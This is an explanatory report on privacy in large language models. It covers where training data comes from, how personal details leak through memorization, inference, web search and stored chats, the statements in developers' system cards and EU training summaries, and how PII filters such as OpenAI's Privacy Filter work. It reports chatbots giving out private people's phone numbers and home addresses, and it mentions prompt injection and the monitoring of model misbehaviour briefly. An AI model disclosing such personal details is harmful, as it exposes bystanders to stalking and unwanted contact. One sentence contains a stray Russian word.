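# Privacy protections in large language models: what developers say they do, and how well it works

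## Whose privacy is at stake when a language model is built and used?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. They run chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Developers train them on very large collections of text, much of it from the public web. This text includes people's names and addresses, their court cases, and their forum posts about illnesses. Users type in a great deal more information about themselves and others. Developers say that they filter personal information out of training data, train models to turn down requests for private details, let users keep their chats out of training, and handle requests for erasure. How well these measures protect someone depends on how their information came into the system and how it might get out.

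### How a model is made and served

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of training data: freely accessible material on the internet, material from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. Programs called crawlers collect the web pages automatically. A website's owner can block OpenAI's crawler with a small instruction file, but the people described on the site don't get that choice. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief (King and Saade, 2026), adds data brokers, licensed content such as Reddit posts, and the data that large platforms already hold on their own users. Developers are reluctant to disclose their sources, so outsiders cannot compile a full list.

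In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly guesses the next word in this text, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make better guesses more likely. In OpenAI's example, the model must complete a sentence about a woman who, instead of turning left, turned some other way. After enough such sentences, it learns that "right" or "around" fits. The finished model is a set of weights with no library of documents, and OpenAI concludes that its models keep no copies of their training data. Models can still reproduce some training passages word for word, which researchers call memorization.

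The next stage is post-training, in which the developer uses smaller sets of examples and human judgments to make the model follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline certain requests. Other companies sometimes train a finished model further on their own records, which is called fine-tuning. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that these records often contain personal details.

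Most people use the model through a chat product, where the developer runs the app and usually stores the conversations. Software companies use the same model through a programming interface (API), which lets their programs send it text and get an answer back. Someone who writes to a shop's help bot may therefore be sending words, through a company in between, to a developer they have never heard of. With a web search tool, the surrounding software fetches current pages and gives their text to the model along with the user's question, so the answer can draw on pages that were never in the training data. Other tools give the model access to mailboxes, calendars and files, and an agent is a system that carries out several such steps by itself.

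### Three groups of people

Training data includes text by or about people who may never have dealt with the developer, such as someone who wrote a blog in 2009. King and Saade point out that the vast majority of these people do not know their data is used this way, so they cannot object.

Users have an account with the company, have accepted its terms, and can usually find some settings. They also disclose far more than a web page would. Du and colleagues describe conversation histories as a store of preferences, habits and secrets. All six large American developers that King and co-authors examined used customers' chats for training by default, and at least two major chatbots offered no way to opt out.

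Privacy is also at stake for people whom users ask about. A landlord might look up a prospective tenant, or a woman might paste in her sister's medical letter and ask what it means. In *Position*, a survey of how these systems expose personal data, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) group everyone who is not a user as bystanders. It helps to distinguish among them, because the sister's letter was never on the web, so more careful handling of training data would not have kept it out of the system. The woman entered it herself, and the privacy settings that govern it are in her account, not her sister's.

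The same individual can belong to all three groups in one afternoon.

### One phone number, four routes to a stranger

In a hypothetical example, Dorota Wilk tunes pianos in Aldermouth, a town of four thousand people. Her mobile number appears in the programme for a 2014 church concert, which the church put online as a PDF and forgot about.

The model itself could output the number if a crawler collected the programme, the developer's filter missed the number, and the model trained on it. A model probably won't memorize a number that appears once on one page, but memorization would be more likely if directory sites copied it onto dozens of pages. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's answers may include personal information about people who appear many times on the public internet.

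Inference is less direct. A model may be able to work out who wrote a text, and someone could then look up the writer's eleven-digit number, though no model can deduce the number from prose style. Suppose Dorota posts under a pseudonym on a patients' forum and mentions her trade, the river and a delayed ferry. A stranger pastes the posts into a chatbot and asks who wrote them. King and Saade write that these models make it easier to unmask pseudonymous authors. Mireshghallah and Li describe a fad in April 2025 in which people gave ChatGPT photographs of dim bars and street corners, and it often identified the location correctly.

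A chatbot with live web search can find the PDF online, so it doesn't need to have memorized its contents or to guess them. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, asked chatbots for his own details. ChatGPT returned a phone number and a former home address, apparently from a records request he had sent to an American agency in 2016 that had ended up online. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all declined to give his number, although Perplexity did give his user name on the messaging service Signal. Novak tested only his own name, but Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, discusses a larger trial by the technology site Futurism, which gave Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures and got correct, current home addresses for at least ten. Search can also find text that human readers would miss. Mireshghallah and Li show ChatGPT's research mode recovering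 the name of someone's cat, a common password-recovery answer, from a comment hidden in a page's code. Even if a developer removed Dorota's number from all its training sets, a chatbot with search could still find the number and give it out.

The fourth route starts when one of her customers asks a chatbot to draft a message to her and pastes in the number. The provider stores the conversation, and an employee or contractor may read it. Mireshghallah and Li report that Google tells Gemini users that human reviewers "read, annotate, and process" conversations. The customer may also share the chat through a link that search engines then index, which is how more than 370,000 Grok conversations became publicly searchable. Or the company may fail to secure its storage. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the security outlet Cybernews found an open storage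 bucket at the AI service 302.ai. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs that contained personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the bucket also held business documents. Nobody has confirmed that anyone malicious accessed it. If the provider trains on the chat, the number also becomes training data, and a later model may reveal it.

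A person's phone number can enter a provider's systems without any conversation. OpenAI's *Privacy and policies*, an index of help pages, describes an optional feature that imports a user's contacts to find other people on the company's services. The feature uses hashed phone numbers, which are codes calculated from the digits, and it is turned on by the user rather than by the people in the address book.

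It is often hard to tell from a model's answer how the model produced it. In *El extraño caso del hombre*, Pérez Colomé (2026) describes Fernando, a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages meant for businesses between August and October 2026, including an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop and a clinic. Where he could check, the callers had mostly got his number from Gemini, and in one case from ChatGPT. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the same number came up for so many unrelated businesses. The number may appear beside a business's name on a web page, or in training text, or it may resemble the numbers a model produces when it makes one up. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and if the model made the number up, there would be no record of Fernando to delete.

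Researchers have studied these routes very unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li used a language model to sort 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and checked a sample by hand. Of these papers, 48.4% were about leakage of training data, 43.6% about direct leakage of chats, 5.8% about inference of personal attributes, and 0.2% about gathering scattered public facts about a person, as a search-equipped chatbot does. The counts depend on how they drew their categories, but a gap this large would remain even if many papers were re-sorted. Published evidence is therefore scarcest for the route that exposed Novak's old address.

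### Personal data and PII

European law protects personal data, which the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Under the full wording, in RGPD's *Article 4 Definitions*, a person may be identified directly or indirectly, through names, identification numbers, location data, online identifiers, or factors specific to their physical, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity. Britain's *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) keeps the same core definition.

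Personally identifiable information (PII) is a narrower set of details that point to a person directly, such as a name, an address, a phone number or an account number. Many of these have a recognisable form, so software called a PII filter can search for them and mask or delete what it finds.

The sentence "The piano tuner in Aldermouth has Parkinson's disease" contains no name or number, so a filter that looks for names and numbers would let it through. But the job, town and illness together identify Dorota to anyone in Aldermouth. The sentence is therefore personal data about her health, a category for which the GDPR sets stricter rules. A developer can thus remove PII thoroughly, truthfully say so, and still train on personal data.

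The legal commentary *Personal Data (Article 4(1) GDPR)* explains that whether someone is identifiable depends on the means people are reasonably likely to use to identify them. The same information can be anonymous to one recipient and personal data to another who knows more. Chatbots that link clues easily would seem to bring more sentences within the definition of personal data, but courts and regulators will have to decide. The definition looks stable for now. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported in October 2026 that the member states want to keep the current wording in the Digital Omnibus, a package of revisions to the EU's digital laws. They still have to negotiate the package with the European Parliament.

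### The rights that developers refer to

Four rights from the GDPR recur in developers' documents. The right of access (Article 15) lets Dorota ask a company whether it processes data about her and obtain a copy. The right to correction, which the regulation calls rectification (Article 16), lets her have wrong data corrected, as when a chatbot gives her number as the parish office's. The right to erasure (Article 17) lets her ask for deletion on certain grounds. The right to object (Article 21) lets her tell a company to stop using her data where it relies on its "legitimate interests" rather than her consent. OpenAI says it relies on legitimate interests for the personal information in its training data, so somebody who never signed up would most naturally use the right to object.

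None of the four is absolute. OpenAI offers them to people "in certain jurisdictions" and weighs each request against considerations such as freedom of expression. It asks for a name, relevant web addresses or examples of the model's output, and sometimes proof of identity. To complain usefully, Dorota would have to know that the model gives out her number, and she would have to send the company more information about herself.

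### Where developers make their privacy statements

Developers spread what they say about privacy over several kinds of document, each with its own readers.

| Document | Main readers | What it usually holds on privacy |
|---|---|---|
| System card, or model card | Researchers, policy staff, companies that build on the model | Training data in outline, filtering, tests and safeguards |
| Public summary of training content | The public, regulators, people with rights in the data | Sources of training data, on a template that the EU AI Act prescribes |
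| Privacy policy | Users and, in part, others whose data the company holds | What the company collects and why, its retention periods (how long it keeps things), legal rights |
| Help page | Users with a practical question | Where a setting is, what it changes, how to send a request |
| Contract | Business customers | What the provider may do with prompts and outputs; sometimes zero data retention, under which it stores neither after answering |

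OpenAI describes its handling of personal information in training data differently for different readers. In *Consumer privacy*, a page for the general public, the company says that it works to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible". In *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which answers a legal duty to describe training data, the company says that it takes steps to reduce personal information but that some of the data may still include it. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the first would probably come away more reassured.

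Business customers get different documents and different treatment. OpenAI tells users of its consumer services that it handles data from business and managed workspaces differently from data in personal accounts, and that the available controls depend on a person's plan and account type. Dorota has no plan or account, and she would have to search for the passages meant for her, which are a few paragraphs on legal rights near the end of a help page about how ChatGPT is developed.

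## What do developers' technical documents say about privacy?

Someone looking for how a developer protects personal information would probably start with the model's system card. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its card, at the end of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), has a two-paragraph privacy section. The training data passage in the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra has one clause about personal information. Between the two cards, OpenAI put more detail into a document for consumers, and a European law introduced a standard form for developers to describe their training data.

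### The five measures listed for GPT-4

OpenAI starts with the privacy risks of GPT-4, which may have learned about people with a large presence on the internet and can also combine facts. In OpenAI's example, GPT-4 matched a phone number from New Jersey with an email address at Rutgers University without searching the web, and explained that it had used the university's location. The university's location and the state's area codes are public knowledge, but OpenAI warned that someone could add outside data and use the model to try to identify a person.

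OpenAI then lists five privacy measures. It fine-tunes the model to reject requests that could violate someone's privacy, removes personal information from the training data "where feasible", and builds automated tests of the model. It also monitors and responds to users' attempts to generate such information, and restricts this use in its terms and policies.

Of these measures, only removing personal information from the training data takes effect before the model has learned anything. Refusal training mainly changes what the model outputs, so a model that declines to give the phone number of Dorota Wilk, the piano tuner, could still have it in its weights. Automated tests don't protect anyone directly, but OpenAI can use them to find where refusals fail. Monitoring works only if OpenAI can recognise a bad request, which is hard when the person asking for Wilk's number may be a customer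 or a stalker. Terms of use deter people who care about keeping their account.

OpenAI also suggested, more tentatively, that longer inputs and better retrieval might limit privacy risks, because the model would depend more on information the user supplies. This has proved only partly right. A model that reads fetched pages needs fewer memorized facts, but those pages may themselves contain personal data, as apparently happened with Novak's old address.

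OpenAI gives no figures in the privacy section. It does not state what kinds of personal information it looked for, how much it removed, or how the model did in the automated tests. Near the start of the same report, it says it will give no further details of how it built the dataset or trained the model, because of competition and the safety implications of large models. It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how much to publish. General readers therefore cannot tell what "where feasible" covers, including whether it covers a number in a scanned concert programme.

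### How the wording changed

OpenAI writes in its *GPT-4o System Card*, "We use advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information from training data." It adopted this sentence in the year after GPT-4 and used it for at least two years. In the same list of filters, OpenAI explains how it removed pictures whose owners had opted out of training. It made a digital fingerprint of each picture and used the fingerprints to find and delete every copy. It doesn't explain how it filters personal information, beyond calling the processes "advanced".

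The same sentence appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), after one sentence on where the data came from and another on filtering for quality and risk. OpenAI used it again for GPT-5.6, as late as 6 August 2026, in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). Four weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reduced the paragraph to one sentence, which says that Astra's data went through OpenAI's processing pipeline, "including to reduce personal information". That passage no longer lists the data sources.

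The cut does not show that OpenAI now filters less, because another OpenAI document about Astra's training data, dated one day before the card, contains the longer sentence twice. The commitment did change after 2023. A company that promises to remove personal information "where feasible" must remove whatever it can, even if it never explains what that is, whereas a company that promises only to reduce personal information could meet that standard by deleting a single phone number from trillions of words. An outsider could not prove either statement false without figures. The repeated sentence also does not show whether OpenAI improved or replaced the filter between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6.

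Of the other measures from 2023, refusal training became part of a larger set of safety tests, and the GPT-5 card includes scores for requests for personal data. Monitoring has expanded for a different reason, which is to catch the model misbehaving. OpenAI now runs automated monitoring on all tool use by Astra in its products for outside users. The monitor has to process what people asked the model to do and at least some of what the tools returned. OpenAI presents the monitoring as a safeguard against the model and leaves readers to infer what it means for users' privacy.

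Other statements about users' privacy appear in descriptions of unrelated tests rather than under headings about privacy. In 2023, OpenAI compared GPT-4 with its predecessor by giving human labelers 5,214 prompts that people had submitted to ChatGPT and the API, along with the models' answers. OpenAI says in a footnote that it first filtered out prompts containing sensitive material, including personally identifiable information. In August 2026, OpenAI measured factual errors partly on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as wrong. It described these conversations as "de-identified" but did not explain there how it had removed the identifying details.

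### The longer account for consumers

In August 2025, the month of GPT-5's release, OpenAI (2025) published a graphic overview of its privacy measures for consumers, which follows data through pre-training, post-training and deployment. The overview describes several separate steps, whereas the system card had one sentence on personal information in training data.

In pre-training, OpenAI takes steps to exclude sources with restricted access and sites that mainly collect personal or sensitive information. It then removes the duplicate content it finds, because repetition makes memorization more likely. After that, an in-house tool called Privacy Filter masks the personal information it finds in the remaining text, leaving the surrounding words in place.

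Excluding data aggregators would not keep out the concert programme with Dorota's number, because the church's website is not an aggregator. It might keep out directory sites that had copied the number, and deduplication might remove some of the remaining copies. Masking would then be the last step that could remove the number before training.

Some other entries in the list offer less protection than their inclusion suggests. OpenAI includes tokenization, which converts text into numbers that stand for words or parts of words. All large language models need some such conversion because they compute with numbers, and it is reversible. If a model has memorized a phone number as a series of tokens, its output converts back into the same phone number. OpenAI also says that it does not index or link the data to individual identities. This is more informative, because it means the company does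 not organize its training text into files on particular people. It may also make Dorota's data harder to find if she asks about it.

The list also includes synthetic data, which is text that OpenAI's existing models write for training new ones. It can replace some text about real people. This protects privacy less if the existing models have memorized personal details and repeat them in what they write.

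OpenAI says that in post-training it has internal and external experts test the model, trains the model not to repeat its training data, and has it refuse requests for private information even when that information is already online. It also separates ChatGPT conversations from users' accounts before training on them, and filters identifying information. Removing the link to an account would do little to protect someone whose message opens with their full name and diagnosis, so their protection depends on the filter. The deployment measures include usage policies, a setting that keeps conversations out of training, and a way to request the removal of "verifiable personal data from model outputs". Because that phrase refers to outputs, a company could honour such a request without changing the model's weights.

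The overview contains much more about data preparation and user choices than the 2023 list does. Monitoring no longer has its own entry, though OpenAI states that it enforces its usage policies. The overview includes expert testing instead of automated evaluations.

The overview has no figures either, though OpenAI says in it that Privacy Filter reached "state-of-the-art precision" and outperformed industry leaders in benchmarks. Precision is the share of flagged items that are flagged correctly. A filter with high precision seldom masks harmless text, which is good for the quality of the training data. Recall, the share of personal information that the filter finds, matters more to people whose details are in the data, but OpenAI makes no claim about it in the overview.

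### A European form without a box for privacy filtering

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form of the summaries that the EU AI Act requires. Much of the notice is about copyright, but the Commission also expects the summaries to help people exercise their data protection rights by bringing together information on what a provider scraped from the web and what it collected from its users. Companies must still give people the information that data protection law requires.

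The template has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model, and gives the size of the training data in very broad ranges. In the second, it describes its data sources, with separate fields for public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else. In the third, it describes how it processed the data.

That last part has one field for respecting copyright holders' opt-outs and another for removing illegal content. The Commission's examples of illegal content are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. There is no field for filtering personal information. The closest is an optional box, 3.3, where the Commission encourages providers to describe other measures that relate to people's rights under EU law.

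Personal data does come up elsewhere in the form. Under the Commission's instructions, the provider's description of private datasets that are not publicly known should indicate the nature of the content, and "personal data" is the first example. For smaller public datasets, the description could include the same information. A provider could therefore disclose that a dataset contains personal data, but the form has no dedicated place to explain what the provider did about it.

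The mandatory fields do not cover data that a model receives while in use, such as the pages a chatbot fetches during a web search, unless the model learns from that data. Even a perfect summary would therefore not show how a chatbot with search could find Dorota's number today.

### The summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than ten trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. A sentence about advanced filtering to reduce personal information appears under both public datasets and user data. The same sentence appears in the earlier *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, so it seems to be standard text rather than an account of what OpenAI did for this model.

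OpenAI leaves the sentence out of the field on websites collected by its own crawler, where it mentions only filtering for "quality and safety". The omission may be a drafting accident, since the sentence refers to training data in general. OpenAI entered "N/A" in the optional box 3.3.

OpenAI answered no when asked whether data from interactions with Astra went into training the model, presumably because nobody outside the company had used it before its release. But OpenAI said it did use data from its other services, and named ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. A ChatGPT user who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that ChatGPT data was not used.

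Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 does not mention filtering personal information. Anthropic states that it works to remove illegal content through "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking", and marks box 3.3 "Not applicable". It is more explicit about user data. It answers yes to both questions on the subject and explains that chats and coding sessions may be used for training if people send feedback or otherwise choose to allow it. It adds that data from its employees' use of internal models may also be used.

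The missing sentence is weak evidence about what Anthropic does, because a company that answered only the questions on the form would leave it out whether its filter was excellent or did not exist. OpenAI's sentence is likewise weak evidence that its filter is good.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both vague where the Commission wanted detail. The template requires them to list the top 10 per cent of crawled domains by size of content, but both instead describe types of site. OpenAI's examples include technical repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". Anthropic adds that the sites include .com, .org and .net domains. In their entries on private datasets, neither company indicates whether the material contains personal data. OpenAI refers to a diverse set of domains and contexts, and Anthropic to diverse domains and content types.

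Dorota could learn from these two summaries that both companies used text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and that both ran their own crawlers. The summaries don't show whether they had collected the church's website. The programme's age would not settle the question either. Anthropic gives March 2024 as the start of its crawling, but it could have collected a 2014 PDF that was still online in 2024.

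An early document from Microsoft was vaguer still. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) examined a "data summary" that accompanied Microsoft's Phi-4 model and resembled the EU template. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The part on user data was missing. The researchers were unsure whether Microsoft meant the file as its official summary.

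The table sets these statements side by side.

| Developer and document | Stage that the privacy statement covers | Main verb | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra system card, passage on training data | Training data | "reduce" | None |
| OpenAI, EU summary for GPT-6 Astra | Public datasets and user data | "reduce" | None |
| OpenAI, overview for consumers | Collection, training and use | "exclude", "remove", "mask", "reject" | A claim of leading precision, without a figure |
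| Anthropic, EU summary for Claude Opus 5 | User data only, through users' choices | None for personal information; "remove" for illegal content | None |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 data summary, as Blankvoort and colleagues report it | No particular stage | "follows" the law | None |

The text for consumers uses firmer verbs than the form that a regulator may check. OpenAI's web page for the public likewise uses firmer verbs than its Californian summary.

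### What the AI Accountability Lab's grades measure

Blankvoort and Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz, of Mozilla, built a way to grade the EU summaries. Their *Methodology* (2026) breaks the template into 242 questions, such as whether a field has an answer and whether a non-specialist could understand it. An evaluator scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies the score by a weight from 1 to 25 that reflects its importance, leaving out questions that do not apply to the model. The results are converted into a percentage and then a letter grade for each of two measures. Transparency covers how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and usefulness covers how easily people can find it, understand it and act on it. An A+ needs at least 95 per cent, a C+ 60 and a D+ 40.

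In their first search, in January 2026, the researchers found five documents to grade, including Microsoft's doubtful one, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab's public list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80 summaries, of which the lab has graded 64. The list also includes 46 models that need a summary, according to the lab's preliminary analysis, but for which the lab could not find one. Fourteen are Google's, six are Anthropic's and four are OpenAI's. There is no central register, so some of these summaries may exist where the researchers did not look, though a member of the public would probably not find them either.

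| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus v1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0 Pro | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
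| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

Apertus, an openly documented Swiss model, has its widest lead over the large companies on usefulness. A D+ means a summary earned between 40 and 50 per cent of the available points, while Apertus earned at least 95 per cent. The large American developers scored close to one another, as did the two Chinese developers in the table. One-grade differences among these developers could easily come from the choice of weights, which the researchers acknowledge is subjective.

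These grades barely measure privacy filtering, and none of the 242 questions is specifically about it. The optional box 3.3 is worth 3 of the 172 points in the part on data processing, while the list of crawled domains is worth 100 points in its own part. A developer could therefore get an A+ without mentioning how it treats personal information. OpenAI's repeated sentence may have slightly lowered its score, because the lab deducts points when a field contains material that belongs elsewhere.

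The lab also assumes that an answer is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it. The researchers did not inspect the underlying data, so a high grade means only that a developer filled in the form well. One person scored the first five documents and another checked the scores, and they recorded no disagreements. Two people scoring separately would have better shown how much the grades depend on the grader. The researchers list as a limitation that they had not yet tried the method with people who want to use the summaries to exercise their data protection rights.

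### Developers' reasons for saying so little

Of the reasons for withholding details about training data, commercial secrecy has the most official support. OpenAI cited competition in 2023, and the European Commission designed its template for public summaries of training data to protect confidential details of how providers select data and train their models. The summaries are meant to be broad in scope but not technically detailed, and providers don't have to give the exact mix of their sources.

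Developers have less reason to keep the results of a privacy filter secret than to withhold a list of sources or the rules they use to pick out good text, which a competitor could copy. Suppose a developer reported that its filter found 95 of every 100 phone numbers in a test sample, but only 60 of every 100 home addresses. Dorota would learn something about her chances from those figures, which would be of almost no help to a competitor trying to build a better model.

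Safety was OpenAI's other reason for withholding details in 2023, and for some safeguards the argument is strong. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI leaves out some of its defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to take control of a model. If OpenAI published all of them, attackers would adapt their pages. The argument is weaker for filters that remove personal details from training data, because someone who puts a phone number in a concert programme isn't trying to defeat a filter. Knowing exactly what a filter misses might still help an attacker choose which details to try to extract from the model. That is a reason to keep the exact detection rules private, but publishing success rates for broad categories would do little to help an attacker.

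Several open developers have managed fuller disclosure. Besides Apertus, the French company Pleias got A+ on both measures for its Baguettotron and Monad models, and Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models, got B+ on both for SmolLM3. All three developers are much smaller than OpenAI or Google, so the cost of filling in the form can't be what holds the large companies back.

These developers have less to disclose, however. In the scorecard that Blankvoort and colleagues published for Apertus, nearly all the questions about crawling and user data did not apply because the provider had answered no to the opening question in each part. Apertus received full marks for transparency on both. Bria AI, an image company, trained only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data. A company with its own crawler, private data deals and hundreds of millions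 of users has more to disclose, and disclosure is riskier for it.

A comparison among commercial developers is fairer, and their grades still differ. The AI Accountability Lab gave the German company Aleph Alpha an A+ for transparency and the chipmaker NVIDIA a B for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, while OpenAI got a C+ and Meta a C. Differences in training data may account for some of the spread, but a company can evidently compete in this market and fill in the form better than the largest developers have. This evidence concerns disclosure about training data as a whole, so it does not establish that open or smaller developers reveal more about how they filter personal information.

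OpenAI gives consumers more detail about its privacy measures than it gives researchers. Its consumer overview separates the exclusion of sites, deduplication and masking, while the system card that researchers read has a single clause on the subject. Developers could also argue that different readers need different documents, since a consumer wants to know which setting to change and has little use for test results by category. But that would not explain why OpenAI's system card has less technical detail than its consumer overview.

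Splitting information between documents also makes more work for the reader. In the user data field of Astra's summary, OpenAI links to a help page on how it uses people's data and to its privacy portal. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that providers put all the relevant information in the summary itself and use links only to expand on it. They also suggest that the EU's AI Office add GDPR information to the user data section, such as the purpose and legal basis for processing, or at least a link to the privacy policy. That would help people with accounts, but Dorota's number would more likely enter the training data through a public dataset or a crawler, and the suggestion does not cover the sections on those sources.

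## How is personal information removed before training, and how much gets through?

Before training, OpenAI excludes certain websites, removes duplicate text and then masks personally identifiable information (PII). Its consumer overview has no figures for these steps, so the evidence on how well such steps work comes from open datasets, a filter that OpenAI released in April 2026, and experiments on smaller models.

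### Leaving out whole websites

OpenAI leaves personal data aggregators out of its training data. This takes little work, because a developer can exclude a list of domains without inspecting their pages, and it removes some of the densest collections of personal data on the web.

However, plenty of personal data is on ordinary websites, such as résumés on people's own sites, and a filter that only blocks a list of aggregators would miss it. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions. They found credit card numbers, passport numbers and, by their estimate, at least 136,000 pictures of résumés. The curators built CommonPool for image models, but they drew it from Common Crawl, the web archive that OpenAI and Anthropic also list among their sources.

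Blocking crawlers today does little about copies they have already made. CommonPool's curators used web snapshots from 2014 to 2022, but many site owners began to restrict AI crawlers only in 2023.

### Removing duplicates

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured how strongly repetition affects memorization. They generated large amounts of text from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often passages from the training data appeared in it. The models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. They also compared a model trained on web text with one trained on the same text after a program had removed repeated passages. The второй model reproduced about a twentieth as much training text as the first.

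The program removed only exact repeats of at least 50 tokens. A phone number is just a few tokens long, so if Dorota's number appeared on dozens of directory pages with different text around it each time, every copy would stay.

Near-copies are a problem too. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye put ten versions of made-up passages into a model's training data, then tested how well they could detect that the model had trained on those passages. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.90 with exact copies and 0.87 with four tokens changed in each copy. Four to eight well-spaced changes would be enough to get past a program that looks for repeats of 50 tokens.

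### Searching for patterns

The older way to find personally identifiable information (PII) is pattern matching. A programmer specifies a format, such as three digits, a hyphen, three digits, a hyphen and four digits for a phone number, and software searches for every string that matches. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) reports that curators of large training sets who filter PII at all tend to use such rules, because most model-based tools are too slow at that scale.

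Subramani and colleagues improved an existing set of rules for detecting personal information and ran it on the Pile, a public training set of 383 billion tokens. From a hand-checked sample, they estimated that about 12.6 million of the 16.4 million email hits were real. The rules were much less accurate for American phone numbers, where only about 278,000 of 1.28 million hits were probably real. The older rules had been wrong about these almost every time. One false hit was 2147483647, a constant used by programmers that begins with 214, the area code for Dallas.

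The same ten digits can be a phone number, a part number or a book's ISBN, and only the surrounding words show which it is. Subramani and colleagues added rules that check nearby text for such terms, but a programmer has to anticipate each case. Names are harder to detect because they have no fixed format. No pattern can distinguish a hospital's switchboard number from a nurse's mobile number, either.

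These figures all measure precision. To measure recall, people would have to read raw training documents and mark everything the rules missed, which would expose the personal information to them. The number of missed items in the Pile is therefore unknown. The phone rules also cover only North American numbers, so they were never meant to find Dorota's.

### How Privacy Filter works

In April 2026 OpenAI released a model called Privacy Filter, the same name as its in-house tool, for anyone to download. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenAI made the released model.

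Privacy Filter began as a small language model, similar in design to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, that had learned to predict the next token. Its developers replaced the last layer, which gave a probability for every possible next token, with one that gives probabilities for 33 labels. They also let the model use the text after each token, where a text generator uses only the text before it. This helps with phrases like "442 222 47571 is my home landline number", in which the clue comes after the digits. Each layer can draw on 128 tokens in either direction.

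The team then trained the model on labelled examples, some from public data and some artificial. A model from the GPT-5 family labelled the public data that had no labels.

Privacy Filter looks for eight categories of information:

- names of private people, including usernames
- their addresses
- their email addresses
- their phone numbers
- web or IP addresses that identify them
- dates that identify them, such as a date of birth
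- account numbers, including those of bank cards
- secrets, such as passwords

Each category has four labels, for the beginning, inside and end of an item and for an item that is a single token. That makes 32 labels, and one more marks ordinary text. A decoding step compares whole sequences of labels and picks the best valid one. An "inside" label, for instance, cannot directly follow ordinary text. Choosing the most likely label for each token separately might mask only the first half of a phone number. The decoding step produces spans, or continuous stretches of text, which other software can replace with a placeholder such as "private phone".

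Six settings control how readily the decoder starts, continues and ends a span. A user can adjust them to mask less text, or to mask more, which raises recall but lowers precision.

Privacy Filter labels a whole text in one pass and uses only 50 million of its 1.5 billion parameters for each token. It can run on a laptop, so a company can mask a document without sending it anywhere. Because it uses little computation, it is also more practical to run over a large training set.

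### What the 98 per cent counts

When it released the filter, OpenAI reported an F1 score of 96 per cent on PII-Masking-300k, a large set of artificial texts with the PII already marked, with precision of 94.04 per cent and recall of 98.04 per cent. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low. On a corrected version of the test, F1 rose to 97.43 per cent, with precision of 96.79 per cent and recall of 98.08 per cent.

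The correction was reasonable and mainly affected precision. GPT-5.4 reviewed items that Privacy Filter had flagged but that were not labeled as PII in the dataset, and judged about 10,000 of them to be real PII. People checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with all of them. But this procedure could not find PII that the dataset's makers and Privacy Filter had both missed.

The recall figure counts tokens, so a filter that masks nine tokens of a ten-token address scores 90 per cent, even if the tenth is the house number. When de Bourcy and colleagues used the stricter method of counting whole items, F1 on the corrected test was 94.2 per cent. They don't give an overall recall for whole items. Their results by language, which appear to count whole items on the uncorrected test, average about 96 per cent.

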